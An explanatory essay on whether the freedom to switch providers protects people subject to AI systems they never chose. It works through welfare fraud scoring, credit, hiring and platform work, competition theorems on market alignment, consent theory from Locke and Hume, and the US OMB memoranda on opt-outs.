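# People Subject to AI Systems They Never Chose: Why Exit Does Not Protect Them and What Can Replace It

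## Who is subject to an AI system, who chose it, and what exit and voice mean

Organisations use AI systems to make or prepare decisions about people, such as whether a benefit claim looks fraudulent, who gets a job interview, whether a bank will lend, and which suspects the police look at first. These people usually had no part in choosing the system, and some never learn that it exists. By contrast, someone who uses a chatbot at home can close it and try another. One argument for tolerating AI systems that fit some people's values badly relies on this freedom to switch. Whether the argument has any force for people who lack that freedom depends first on who is subject to the system and who chose it.

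### Vendor, buyer, caseworker, claimant

In an invented example, Ines claims housing benefit from her city's welfare office. The office has bought a licence for a software company's program, which scores every claim from 0 to 100 for the risk of fraud. The office investigates any claim that scores above 70. Ines's claim scores 74, and a caseworker sees the score and suspends her payments until an investigator has looked into the claim. The company is the system's vendor, the office is its buyer, and the caseworker is its operator. Ines is its subject because it makes, or helps someone make, a decision about her, and she never chose it.

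The European Union's AI Act defines terms for the vendor and the buyer. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, the online text of the Act's definitions, a "provider" develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. The updated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows that the 2026 amendments changed neither definition. The article has no equivalent term for Ines. It mentions "affected persons" in its definition of AI literacy but does not define them, and it defines a "subject" only as a person who takes part in testing a system in real-world conditions. "Operator" can mislead too, because in the Act it covers providers, deployers, importers and the like, so it refers to the welfare office rather than the man at the screen.

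*Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025), which proposes automating part of the impact assessments under the Act, supplies the missing term by distinguishing the "user" from the "AI subject". At an automated passport gate, for example, the immigration officer overseeing the gate is the user and the passenger walking through it is the AI subject. The paper also proposes that assessors record whether the subject's contact with the system is active or passive and informed or uninformed, and whether the subject can check or change the output. Ines was less informed than the passenger, who can at least see the gate, because she knew that she was making a claim but did not know about the score.

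The caseworker may not protect her from the software. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) describes "decision makers" as buffers, such as a physician who protects a patient from a bad AI recommendation, but adds that some have no incentive to side with the "decision subject". *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) warns that people may also follow a computer's recommendation because it seems rational or infallible, and gives the example of a bank employee who decides on a loan after a system has assessed the customer's creditworthiness. It finds many of the discrimination risks similar whether the automation is full or partial.

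One party can hold two roles. A delivery platform that writes its own dispatch software is both vendor and buyer. If the caseworker's manager requires him to use the scoring tool, he is a subject as well as its operator, because he did not choose it.

A case from Arkansas shows how differently an algorithm's consequences can fall on the people subject to it, the state that chose it and the vendor that developed it. The state adopted an algorithm from the vendor interRAI to set the hours of home care for people on Medicaid (public health insurance for Americans on low incomes), and the new system brought severe cuts. One beneficiary wrote to ask the state to turn the algorithm off and return to human assessment. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) reports that this took three years and a court ruling. The state then paid three plaintiffs a settlement of $460,000,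 none of which came from interRAI, and hundreds of other beneficiaries received no compensation.

The Arkansas campaign was one of 40 against algorithmic systems that Johnson and colleagues examined. The organisations responsible had abandoned 24 of the systems, and they abandoned those in consumer products faster than those they used on other people. The researchers' explanation is that consumers tend to know an algorithm is there and have more power to resist it, whereas subjects may be unaware of it. They chose the cases partly because they were well documented, so we can't infer a rate for algorithms in general from them. They also observe that a stand-alone chatbot is easier to switch off than software on which an agency has built its procedures, so awareness is not the only difference between the two groups.

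### Where these systems occur, and what kinds there are

Most of the relevant settings appear in *Annex III* of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which lists high-risk uses. In welfare and public services, authorities use AI to judge who is eligible for benefits or healthcare, and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. In policing, officers use it to estimate the risk that a person will commit or fall victim to a crime, and to assess how reliable evidence is. Lenders use it to score creditworthiness. In hiring, employers use it to target job advertisements, filter applications and evaluate candidates. In platform work, such as app-based ride-hailing and delivery, software assigns jobs and monitors workers' performance, and the Annex covers both functions in working relationships generally. The last setting is a tool that an employer makes staff use, such as an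 assistant that drafts a call-centre worker's replies. The Annex's wording covers such a tool if it also allocates work or evaluates the worker, but apparently not if it only drafts. The Annex lists uses that legislators thought risky, so it doesn't show how common each one is.

The software comes in three broad kinds. Fixed rules are instructions that people wrote in advance, such as "investigate any claim where the stated income differs from the tax record by more than a tenth." A statistical scoring program finds the features that went with fraud in old files and rates each new claim by how closely it resembles them, so Ines's score of 74 would partly reflect whom earlier investigators chose to pursue. A language model learns from very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. An office might use one to summarise Ines's file for the caseworker, and the summary might leave out the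 letter that explains her situation.

Buyers can combine all three. The legal label may vary, because the Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate an output, and a short list of hand-written rules arguably doesn't do that. Johnson and colleagues counted hand-coded rules alongside machine-learning models, which makes sense from the subject's side, since Ines's rent is late whichever kind of system is used.

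### Exit and voice

The standard terms exit and voice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state that serves them gets worse. Exit means leaving for another provider, and voice means staying and trying to change the current one. Voice includes complaints, appeals, votes, bargaining and protest. Loyalty, his third term, is the attachment that keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment.

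Voice comes in degrees. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices* (2020) applies Hirschman's terms to San Francisco's public schools, where families submit a ranked list and an algorithm assigns the places. The list gives families a limited form of voice, because they can tell the district which schools they prefer but not why. According to the paper, only privileged families have the option of exit.

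Exit lets a person escape a bad provider, and it warns the provider by taking away business. The first can happen without the second. Someone who changes supermarkets gets better bread that same evening, but the old supermarket will notice only if enough customers do the same, and will act only if the lost sales hurt. One of the examples that set Hirschman thinking was the Nigerian railway, which lost freight to lorries and failed to improve, partly because public money cushioned the loss and partly because of which customers left first. A welfare office may be even less sensitive, because it pays out less when a claimant gives up.

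The difference between the jobs also helps clarify what counts as exit. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction* (2026), an experiment on AI in recruitment, classifies an appeal as voice and an opt-out, meaning access to a human from the start, as exit. An applicant who opts out avoids the software, but she has not exited in the stricter sense of leaving one provider for another. She is still applying to the same employer, which has lost no applicant and at most pays for a reviewer's time.

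The vendor's customer is the welfare office, which can buy another product when the contract ends. Ines deals with the office, and she can't switch to another because her city has only one. The office may well be able to threaten the vendor with a loss of business, but it will do so for its own reasons, which might include high prices or bad press. They will include Ines's late rent only if something makes the office care about it.

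According to the exit argument, an AI system that fits a person's values badly is tolerable if she can use a different one instead. Her freedom to leave protects her, and the prospect of losing her gives the provider a reason to do better. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) formalises a version of this argument for a user who consults competing AIs and then acts on the advice herself. A related argument treats staying as a kind of consent. But *Lecture I* (2024), a philosophical lecture on government by algorithm, argues that staying under a regime gives it authority only if the alternative was reasonable, so a choice between two awful regimes legitimises neither.

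### What a person wants and what others owe her

The exit argument is about misalignment, a gap between what a system pursues and something on the person's side, which needs to be specified. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes between aligning an AI with a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (the ones her choices show), ideal preferences, interests and values. Gabriel prefers to look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. Moving from preferences to fair principles matters a good deal for someone in Ines's position, because a fair principle can go against what she wants.

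If a claimant's income is over the limit for housing benefit and the office refuses her claim, she is disappointed, but nobody has wronged her, because she had no right to the money. If her income is under the limit and the office refuses her anyway, it has withheld something it owes her. The office also wrongs her if its software underpays her by a few euros a month, even if she never notices and so never complains. An assessor therefore cannot tell whether a system gives people what they are owed by counting complaints or asking claimants how satisfied they are.

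An office can owe a person more than money. Someone with no right to a benefit may still have a right to a decision based on true facts and a lawful procedure. In hiring, this is often all an applicant is owed, since an employer must assess her without unlawful discrimination but does not have to give her the job. The American court rulings against the Medicaid algorithms of Arkansas and Idaho concerned due process law and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to Johnson and colleagues. These laws govern how a state makes decisions. People may also be owed more than the law grants them. If a legislature sets an unjustly low income limit, a claimant will get less than she ought to have even from software that applies the limit perfectly.

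The exit argument works best for wants. If someone dislikes a chatbot's tone, switching to another chatbot solves her problem completely. The argument is weaker for entitlements, even when people can go elsewhere, because an office that owes Ines three months' rent still owes it after she moves to another city.

### False positives and thresholds

A fraud score wrongs people mostly through its mistakes. A false positive is a person the system wrongly flags, in this case an honest claimant marked as a likely fraudster. The number of false positives depends partly on the quality of the score and partly on the threshold, the score above which the system flags someone. In Ines's case the threshold is 70.

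Some invented figures show how it works. Say the office has 10,000 claimants, of whom 200 are committing fraud.

| Threshold | People flagged | Fraudsters among them | False positives | Fraudsters missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 500 | 120 | 380 | 80 |
| 85 | 150 | 75 | 75 | 125 |

Raising the threshold from 70 to 85 spares 305 honest people and lets another 45 fraudsters through. Ines, whose score is 74, would keep her payments under the higher threshold, even though neither her claim nor the software had changed. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error unless the score perfectly separates honest from dishonest claimants, so whoever picks the threshold, in this case the office, trades one kind of error against the other.

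The same results can also sound very different depending on the denominator. At a threshold of 70 the system flags 380 of 9,800 honest claimants, just under 4 per cent, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that it leaves 96 per cent of honest people alone. But those 380 make up 76 per cent of the 500 people it flags. An investigator who opens Ines's file knowing only that the system flagged it should think she is probably innocent. Fraud is so rare in this population that a small share of the honest claimants is still more people than most of the dishonest ones.

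In lending, the scale commonly runs the other way. A high score means a good risk, and lenders approve applicants who score above the threshold. A false positive is then a reliable borrower whom the system marks as a bad risk because her score fell below it.

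## The argument that competition makes a misaligned system tolerable

No AI system suits everyone it affects, so judging one requires a standard that an imperfect system can meet. According to the exit argument, whether a system meets that standard depends on the whole range of systems on offer. One version of the argument is an economic claim about the results of competition, and the other is a claim in political philosophy about consent, so evidence for one gives little support to the other.

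### Two biased models and one patient

Suppose a patient needs one of two drugs. On a scale from 0 to 1, drug A is worth 0.7 to her and drug B 0.5, but she doesn't know that. She can consult two AI models, one run by each drug's maker. Both have learned from far more cases than she will ever see. Each company wants patients to recover, but also wants to sell its own drug. The table shows how much each party values her taking each drug.

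| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Maker of B | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Maker of A | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Average of the two makers | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Neither model is aligned with the patient, and the maker of B would prefer her to take the worse drug. But the maker of A overrates its own drug by 0.3 and underrates the rival's by 0.3, and the maker of B has the opposite biases, so the average of the two makers' values matches the patient's exactly.

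She is protected by how the companies behave when she can compare their models and switch, so she never sees these numbers or has to average them. If she starts with the model from the maker of B, it steers her to B. The maker of A gets 0.2 from that outcome and would get 1.0 if she took A, so it has a strong reason to win her over with honest advice. Once she is taking A, the maker of B can win her back only with advice that would leave her better off, and no such advice exists. She therefore ends up with the drug that a model built purely for her benefit would have recommended.

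### From the example to a theorem

Collina and colleagues prove that this works far more generally. Their user, Alice, has to choose an action *a*, and which action is best depends on a state of the world *y* that she can't observe, such as what is actually wrong with her. Her utility, meaning how good the result is for her, is $u_A(a,y)$. She can talk to *k* AI providers, all called Bob, and provider *i* has a utility $U_i(a,y)$ of its own, which depends on what Alice does. The central assumption, which they call approximate market alignment, is that some weighted combination of the providers' utilities comes close to hers. The combination has the form

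$$M(a,y)=c+w_1U_1(a,y)+\dots+w_kU_k(a,y)$$

The weights $w_1,\dots,w_k$ are nonnegative and add up to 1, and *c* is a constant. For every action *a* and state *y*, the gap $|u_A(a,y)-M(a,y)|$ must be at most ε. In the drug example, both weights are one half, and *c* and ε are zero. Geometrically, Alice's utility must lie in or near the convex hull of the providers' utilities, which is the set of all such weighted averages, but it doesn't have to be close to any single provider's utility.

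Each provider first commits to a policy, a fixed way of answering, much as a company fixes a model's weights before releasing it. Alice sees what is on offer, uses it as well as she can, and acts. The theorems apply to every Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no provider could do better by changing its policy while the others keep theirs.

In the simplest theorem, Alice consults all the providers. If a perfectly aligned AI could have taught her which action was best, then in every equilibrium she does at most 2ε worse than she would have with that AI. If ε is 0.05, she loses at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

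The proof starts from the fact that any provider could switch to the policy that a perfectly aligned AI would use. In equilibrium none of them gains by switching, so each likes the present outcome at least as well as the one that would follow from the switch. A weighted sum of the providers' preferences is nearly the same as Alice's, so the present outcome can't be much worse for her than the ideal one. The sum can differ from her preferences by up to ε on each of the two outcomes, so the present one is at most 2ε worse for her.

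Another theorem covers a less calculating Alice, who reports her beliefs honestly and chooses better actions more often than worse ones, but doesn't always choose the best. She still gets close to the best possible result, provided that her knowledge and the AIs' knowledge overlap in a particular technical sense. Her inconsistent choices lower her result by at most log|A|/λ, where |A| is the number of actions available and λ measures how consistently she picks the better one. With ten actions and a λ of 50, this loss is just under 0.05. The bound on her total loss also includes 2ε and an error that shrinks as the conversations get longer.

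In the theorem closest to everyday exit, Alice tries all the providers and then deals with only one. Its 2ε guarantee requires no assumption about who knows what. A provider that serves her badly loses her to any rival willing to serve her better, and market alignment implies that such a rival exists.

Consulting several biased advisers is not enough by itself. In the paper's example, a judge hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, and her utility is exactly the sum of theirs. The defendant is guilty with a probability of two thirds. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor can do no better than reveal nothing, because a judge who learns nothing will convict. The defence lawyer's best plan is to present all innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones as innocent. The judge then acquits half of the guilty, and her average utility is 5/3, compared with 2 under full information.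 She loses out even though the biases balance exactly, because neither lawyer has adjusted to the other's presence. Two vendors who are each confident of keeping their own customers could leave those customers in the same position.

### Whether real systems err in balancing directions

Market alignment could come about through commercial biases that cancel, as they do between drug makers whose gains are each other's losses. It could also come about by luck, if developers all aim at the user's interests and their random errors average out across enough models. With ten possible actions and ten possible states, a formula from Collina and colleagues gives 415 independent models as enough for a 95 per cent chance that ε is at most 0.1. Fewer might be enough, but 415 is far more than the number of companies that build leading AI systems. The calculation also assumes that the models' errors are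 independent, and models trained on similar data may well share errors.

The experiments are more encouraging. In one, the human user was represented by a small OpenAI model's scores for 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, given after a prompt told it to answer from gut feeling, like an everyday person. The researchers then had a language model reword the prompt 100 times to create 100 slightly different "AIs". The best weighted combination of the 100 matched the original scores with a mean squared error about 52 per cent lower than the best single AI's. On the MovieLens dataset of film ratings, where the target was human viewers' average rating, the reduction was about 71 per cent, or about 75 per cent when the weights did not have to add up to 1. A plain average did badly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single AI.

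These gains look larger than they are because they are measured in squared error. Cutting squared error by 52 per cent reduces the typical error by about 31 per cent, and a 71 per cent cut reduces it by about 46 per cent. The ETHICS result is partly a product of the test's design, because a language model played the "human" and the AIs worked from paraphrases of its prompt. The researchers repeated the test with prompts for quite different characters, including a utilitarian, a legal analyst and a social justice advocate, and report consistent results.

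OpinionQA contains individual Americans' answers to Pew Research Center opinion surveys, along with nine language models' answers to the same questions. For 50 randomly drawn respondents in each of four surveys, the best non-negative combination of models came closer to people's answers than the best single model did, though the paper does not report the difference as a percentage.

None of those tests involved competing providers. To study competition, the researchers computed the equilibria of small artificial markets with up to six providers. Even in the worst equilibrium, the user never did worse than the theoretical floor and usually did better. In most cases, she gained a good deal when a second provider was added. The researchers describe these experiments as simple and stylised. They also concede that the theory assumes a user who draws correct conclusions from everything she hears,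 and providers who reach an equilibrium that is very hard to compute. It is therefore plausible, but not yet established, that a varied market can serve a person even when no single provider suits her.

### Many users and one policy

A real market has millions of users with differing preferences, whereas the model has only Alice. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users, each of whom picks her own provider. If providers can offer each user a different policy, the guarantee still holds for every user, provided that a provider's interest in one user's action doesn't depend on what other users do, and that each user's utility is close to a weighted combination of the providers' interests in her. Providers then compete for each user separately. A provider can improve its offer to a neglected user without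 changing its offers to others, so no user stays neglected for long.

The guarantee can fail completely when each provider has to give everyone the same policy. In the paper's counterexample, two patients have the same illness, and exactly one of ten treatments will cure it. The right treatment is worth 0.9 to each patient and no treatment is worth 0.1. A blind guess is worth 0.09 on average, so an uninformed patient does nothing. Two providers know the right treatment. The first gains 1/3 if patient one gets it and 2/3 if patient two does nothing, and the second provider's gains are the same with the patients swapped. If both providers stay silent, both patients do nothing and each provider gets 2/3. A provider that published the answer would inform both patients and get only 1/3. So both stay silent, and each patient gets 0.1 instead of 0.9. With personal policies, each provider could have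 told only one patient, and together they would have informed both.

A shared policy works under a stronger condition, at least where providers can reveal everything they know. A provider's own utility must be close to a weighted sum of its users' utilities, so that the provider in effect cares about them. Even then, a new user can break the guarantee. In another of the paper's examples, a provider serves one user perfectly until a second arrives whom it would rather keep uninformed. It then stops informing both, and the first user's result drops from 1 to 2/3. With personal policies, a new user can't weaken the guarantee that earlier users had.

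The OpinionQA data suggest that such guarantees might serve some groups less well than others. When the researchers treated demographic groups as the users, the very conservative were consistently the political group that the models' combined answers fitted worst. The error for the hardest groups to fit was 5 to 20 per cent above the average. Errors were roughly 30 to 40 per cent larger under the stronger condition than under the weaker one. The stronger condition's guarantee also gets looser for any group to which every provider gives little weight. With a single provider, the multiplier for the worst-served group ranged from about 7 for the best model to more than 10,000 for the worst, and adding one or two providers reduced it by orders of magnitude. The language models in the data weren't competing for these groups, so the figures show whether the conditions could hold, not whether anyone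 benefited.

A buyer such as a welfare office or a lender typically applies one policy to everybody, and often it should. If each claimant had a different fraud threshold, claimants would have good reason to question whether they were being treated fairly. So the version of the theorem with the strongest guarantee fits chatbots with user accounts much better than official decisions.

### When someone else does the choosing

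In the drug example, the patient chose the model herself. In this version, her insurer chooses it. Drug B is cheaper, and the insurer, which weighs the bill together with her recovery, values A at 0.4 and B at 0.6. It tries both models and licenses one, and she gets whichever drug that model recommends.

Market alignment still holds, but now for the insurer. A weight of 5/6 on the maker of B and 1/6 on the maker of A gives 0.5 for drug A and 0.7 for drug B, and adding a constant of −0.1 gives exactly the insurer's values of 0.4 and 0.6, so every step of the proof still applies. The maker of B wins the contract with a model that recommends B, the maker of A can't offer the insurer anything it prefers, and the patient gets 0.5 instead of 0.7. Competition is working as it should, but it serves the insurer because the insurer chooses the model, and more competition would only make drug B more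 certain.

Collina and colleagues' illustration of their theory has this structure. Alice, who consults the drug companies' models, is a doctor who wants the best treatment for her patients. The patients do well because of that assumption about her, which is not derived from any theorem. When introducing the version in which Alice deals with a single provider, the researchers remark that "Alice or her employer" might sign a contract after a trial period. The mathematics is the same either way, but the guarantee applies to whoever signs, which matters a great deal to an employee who has to work with the system.

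### Staying as consent

The other version of the exit argument rests on consent, so it could survive even where results are poor, since people may consent to things that are bad for them. Its classic source is chapter VIII of John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (Toronto Metropolitan University edition), which starts from the premise that people are by nature free and equal, and that nobody can come under another's political power without consenting to it. Since hardly anyone has ever signed an agreement with a government, Locke needed a kind of consent that people could give without noticing. *Consenting Adults*, a Justice Harvard course page, summarises his answer as the claim that we tacitly consent to taxes passed by a majority when we choose to live in a society. Applied to AI, the argument would be that someone who knows how her bank uses a scoring system, and keeps her account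 there, has accepted the system.

The best-known reply is in Hume's 1748 essay *Of the Original Contract*. Notes on the essay from Pomona College separate two of his arguments. The first is that most people think they owe allegiance to their government because they were born under it, and it makes no sense to infer a choice from the behaviour of someone who denies having made one. The second is that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. Hume compares him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man doesn't freely consent to the captain's rule by remaining on board, because he "must leap into the ocean, and perish, the moment he leaves her."

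The two arguments apply to different people. Hume's passenger knows he is on a ship but has nowhere else to go. Ines, the claimant who was never told about her fraud score, fails the test of belief before the question of alternatives comes up, because she can hardly have accepted a score she had never heard of. Telling her about it would answer that objection, but she would still have no alternative.

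Hume's reply counts against treating people as consenting when they have no alternative, but it leaves room for consent when they have real ones. The American philosopher Robert Nozick built a social ideal on that possibility in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines a framework in which people found, join and leave all kinds of communities. Because members join freely and may leave, a community may impose rules on them that Nozick, a libertarian, would never allow a state to impose. The freedom to leave also makes communities compete, since those that treat people badly lose them to better ones.

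Nozick saw that the real world falls short of this ideal. Moving costs money, finding out about other communities takes effort, and some communities may keep their members ignorant of the alternatives to stop them leaving. He also thought that children would have to learn what other communities exist. The ideal depends on solving these practical problems, because a strict community whose members can't make an informed choice to leave is a small authoritarian state.

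Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, proposes making it easier for users to leave an AI provider. She objects that people can't take the history they build up with one company's AI to a competitor, and she calls for an architecture that makes four promises. Users would prove their identity to get the most dangerous capabilities, operators would be unable to read what users do, local institutions such as libraries would run systems in a federation, and people could take their accumulated context to another provider, as they can take a phone number to another carrier. Stanger argues that the last promise, portability, gives the others the force of rights. She calls someone who can leave a citizen and writes that "a person who cannot is a subject."

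Portability would help someone whose main obstacle to switching chatbots is losing two years of conversations. It would do little for the patient whose insurer picked the model, because she has no rival model to carry her records to. Stanger's distinction is also too strict if we take it literally. Hume's peasant can't leave his country, but if he could vote and go to court, he would be more of a citizen than her distinction allows. What might justify a system that people can't leave is a separate question. Her own proposal goes beyond exit, since each library's AI would shut down unless a local board voted to renew it.

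### What both versions need

The theorems and the philosophy come from different traditions, yet they depend on much the same facts about a person's situation.

1. She chooses the system herself. If an insurer or an employer chooses, competition works for them, and her staying expresses no decision about the system.

2. She bears the result of her choice. Suppose a patient picks a model because it recommends antibiotics freely. She may be delighted with it, while other people bear the cost of resistant bacteria. Her satisfaction is no evidence of their welfare, and she can't consent on their behalf.

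3. She can compare. She has to know that the system exists, know what else is available, and be able to tell which serves her better. This is harder than it sounds, because a patient who recovers slowly on drug B never finds out how she would have done on drug A. A doctor with hundreds of patients can tell more easily, and an insurer with millions more easily still, so the parties best able to compare are often not the ones who take the drug.

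4. The alternatives differ in the right way. If both models valued the drugs at 0.4 and 0.8, no weighting of the two would ever favour drug A, and switching would change nothing except the logo. Different prices or a friendlier tone wouldn't help either. The models have to differ in the respect in which they fail her. Consent, too, needs an alternative that is reasonable.

5. She can afford to leave. The theorems let Alice switch for nothing. In the drug example, the better model is worth 0.2 more to her, so if switching costs her more than that in money, time or lost records, she will stay with the worse one and its maker can safely go on recommending B. For Hume's passenger the cost of leaving was his life, and a smaller cost weakens the inference from staying to consent in proportion to how hard it is for that person to bear.

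These conditions apply to individuals rather than markets, so they can hold for one user of a system and fail for another. A patient who pays for her own treatment and picks her own model may meet all five. Her neighbour may take a drug that the same model recommended, but he fails the first condition if an insurer picked the model for him.

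## Checking whether a person can really leave

People subject to an AI system can sometimes still choose between the organisations that use one. A borrower can't tell her bank which scoring program to license, but she may be able to borrow from another bank. To find out whether the exit argument applies to her, an assessor has to look at the organisation she deals with and what would happen if she left it.

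### Five questions

1. Does she know that the organisation uses the system, and does she know early enough to act?
2. Is there another provider of the same thing that would take her?
3. Does that provider use a different system?
4. What would leaving cost her in money, time and lost rights?
5. Does the buyer lose anything when she goes?

The first four questions are about whether she can get away from the system, and the last is about whether her leaving would give the buyer a reason to improve it for the people who stay.

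An assessor shouldn't add up the answers, because a single "no" can outweigh several encouraging ones. Timing matters too, because an applicant who learns about the software only in her rejection letter can perhaps appeal, but she has lost the chance to go elsewhere first.

Brand names don't reliably show whether a rival's system is different, since two lenders may buy scores from the same company or train their own programs on the same credit records.

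A person who leaves can lose rights as well as money and time. In many countries, for instance, workers who resign wait longer for unemployment benefits than workers who are dismissed.

### Six settings

The answers in the table are judgements about typical arrangements, not measurements, and a particular person may be better or worse off.

| Setting | Does she know? | Another provider? | Different system there? | Cost of leaving | Does the buyer lose? | Verdict |
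|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Often not | No | Does not arise | The benefit, or a move to another area | No, it saves money | No exit |
| Policing | Rarely | No | Does not arise | Keeping away from places the police watch | No | No exit |
| Credit | Partly | Often | Sometimes | Time, perhaps a higher interest rate | Some profit, if she would have repaid | Real exit for some borrowers |
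| Hiring | Often not | Usually | Uncertain | Time, and the job she wanted | Little, if applicants are plentiful | Weak exit |
| Platform work | Partly | In some cities | Usually, though it may work in a similar way | Ratings, bonuses, income during the change | Little, unless many leave | Partial exit |
| Employer-mandated tool | Yes | Depends on the job market | Uncertain | Wages, seniority, perhaps unemployment benefit | Yes, a trained worker | Exit at a high price |

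A welfare claimant has no other state to apply to. Ines could move to another city, but she would have to pay for the move, find a home and start a new claim, and the office there might use the same program.

A passer-by cannot refuse a police face recognition scan. If she notices a sign in time, she can take another street, but she then loses the use of the first one without any loss to the police. Someone whom a program rates as likely to commit a crime doesn't have even that option, because the program uses records, not where she walks.

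Exit comes closest to working in credit. Suppose one bank's program rejects a reliable borrower who wants €10,000 over three years. A second bank uses a different program and lends her the money, but at 11 per cent a year instead of 8. She pays about €500 more in interest and has to spend time applying again. The first bank loses the profit on a good loan, but it never learns that she repaid the second bank, so its own records contain no sign of the mistake. Having many banks to choose from hardly helps a borrower with an old default that every lender can see.

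A job applicant can usually apply elsewhere, but an employer with 300 applicants for one post will not notice that she has left. Leaving therefore helps her only if other employers' software judges her differently, and the evidence on shared hiring algorithms gives some reason to doubt that it does.

A courier may be able to work for two delivery apps at once and switch between them from one evening to the next. That makes leaving easier for her than for most workers, but she usually can't take her ratings with her. Losing her will affect the platform if couriers are scarce, but hardly at all if others are waiting for work.

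The call-centre worker whose employer makes her use an AI assistant is better off than Ines in two ways. She knows about the assistant, because it is on her screen all day, and if she left, her employer would have to pay to recruit and train a replacement. But she can only get rid of the assistant by giving up her job, so her threat to leave is credible only if she has good prospects elsewhere.

How easily people can leave therefore varies between settings and between people in the same setting. A lender might show that eight in ten of the applicants it rejects find a loan elsewhere on similar terms. That would be a good reason to worry less about those eight, but a lender that relies on the exit argument would still need some other justification for how it treats the other two.

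### Offering a route without AI

Where people cannot leave, the buyer can offer them an opt-out, which lets them have the same decision made without the AI. An opt-out puts less pressure on the buyer than exit would, because the buyer doesn't lose anyone. Its value also depends on the alternative route. If the caseworker on the human route still sees Ines's score of 74, opting out has removed little of the AI's influence on her case.

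The US government tried to make opt-outs standard across its own agencies. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how federal agencies run, issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). For AI that affects people's rights, it required agencies to give individuals a convenient way to refuse the AI and deal with a human instead, as long as this was practicable and lawful. The opt-out had to be prominent and easy to find. OMB considered this option especially important where people could reasonably expect an alternative, or where the lack of one would restrict access to a service.

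Exceptions narrowed this opt-out considerably. Agencies did not have to offer it for AI they used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud or cybersecurity incidents, or to conduct a criminal investigation. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive the opt-out by showing that the human alternative would be less fair, for instance to a protected group, or that offering it would impose undue hardship on the agency.

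If Ines had been claiming from a federal agency, the fraud exception would have kept her in the scoring program. The agency would still have had to notify her if the AI led to an adverse decision, tell her how to contact the agency, and inform her of any right to appeal. M-24-10 therefore gave someone in her position some voice after an adverse decision but did not let her exit the program beforehand.

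OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), which responds to public comments on the draft, says that an opt-out may not be appropriate for fraud detection, presumably because fraudsters would be the first to use it. But an agency could have a caseworker check the file of everyone who opts out of the software. The objection would then be the cost of caseworkers rather than the risk of evasion. The exception also falls hardest on honest people with high scores, who make up 380 of the 500 people flagged in the invented figures for Ines's office.

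The burden on agencies is a serious objection to requiring opt-outs and appeals. Stanford RegLab (2024), a research group, urged OMB to treat AI that makes determinations about people differently from low-risk tools, such as software that turns scanned documents into text. It warned that special AI appeals could overwhelm some systems, and gave the Postal Service as an extreme example of an agency that can't let individuals opt out. OMB's final memo, M-24-10, limited the rights-impacting category to AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or entity, which excludes most of these low-risk tools.

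For AI that does make determinations, the staff time needed to offer a human-only review depends largely on how many people opt out. Suppose each review takes half an hour and an office has 10,000 claimants. If 5 per cent opt out, the office needs 250 hours of caseworkers' time. If everyone does, it needs 5,000 hours, or roughly three full-time caseworkers for a year. Most offices could probably spare 250 hours but may not be able to spare 5,000. If every claimant did opt out, though, there would probably be a problem with the software.

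### What changed in 2025

In April 2025, OMB, under President Trump, rescinded M-24-10 and issued M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memorandum lists seven minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment and continued monitoring. Agencies that cannot meet them must stop using the AI unless the chief AI officer grants a waiver. The list includes no general opt-out and no duty to notify people harmed by AI-based decisions.

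Agencies must still, "when appropriate", give people access to timely human review and a chance to appeal negative effects. A person can therefore ask for human review after a decision, but has no general way to ask for a human at the start.

The new memorandum mentions opting out only in its rules for pilot programmes. An agency may run a small, temporary pilot without following the minimum practices if, among other things, people can opt in and out "when possible", with enough notice to make an informed decision. Oddly, someone may be able to refuse a system during the pilot but lose that option once the agency adopts it permanently, which is when a system that suits her badly would start to harm her most.

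Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compare the two texts and find more continuity than change. The definition of AI, the minimum practices required for use, and the public inventories of what agencies use all carried over. They single out the loss of notice and opt-out as a sign of a shift away from individual rights and redress. Friedler contributed to the Biden memorandum, so she isn't a neutral judge of its successor, but the texts confirm the two deletions. Their conclusion about redress goes a little too far, because the provision on review and appeal remains, though in weaker wording.

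Both memoranda also cover fewer people than their titles suggest. Both exclude systems that only follow rules written by humans, so neither protects a claimant who loses benefits because of a hand-coded rule. Both apply to federal agencies, and in 2024 OMB rejected requests to extend the practices to state and local governments that run federally funded programmes. They would not have covered Arkansas's algorithm for home-care hours, for example. OMB also states in M-25-21 that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person can't rely on it alone to demand a human review.

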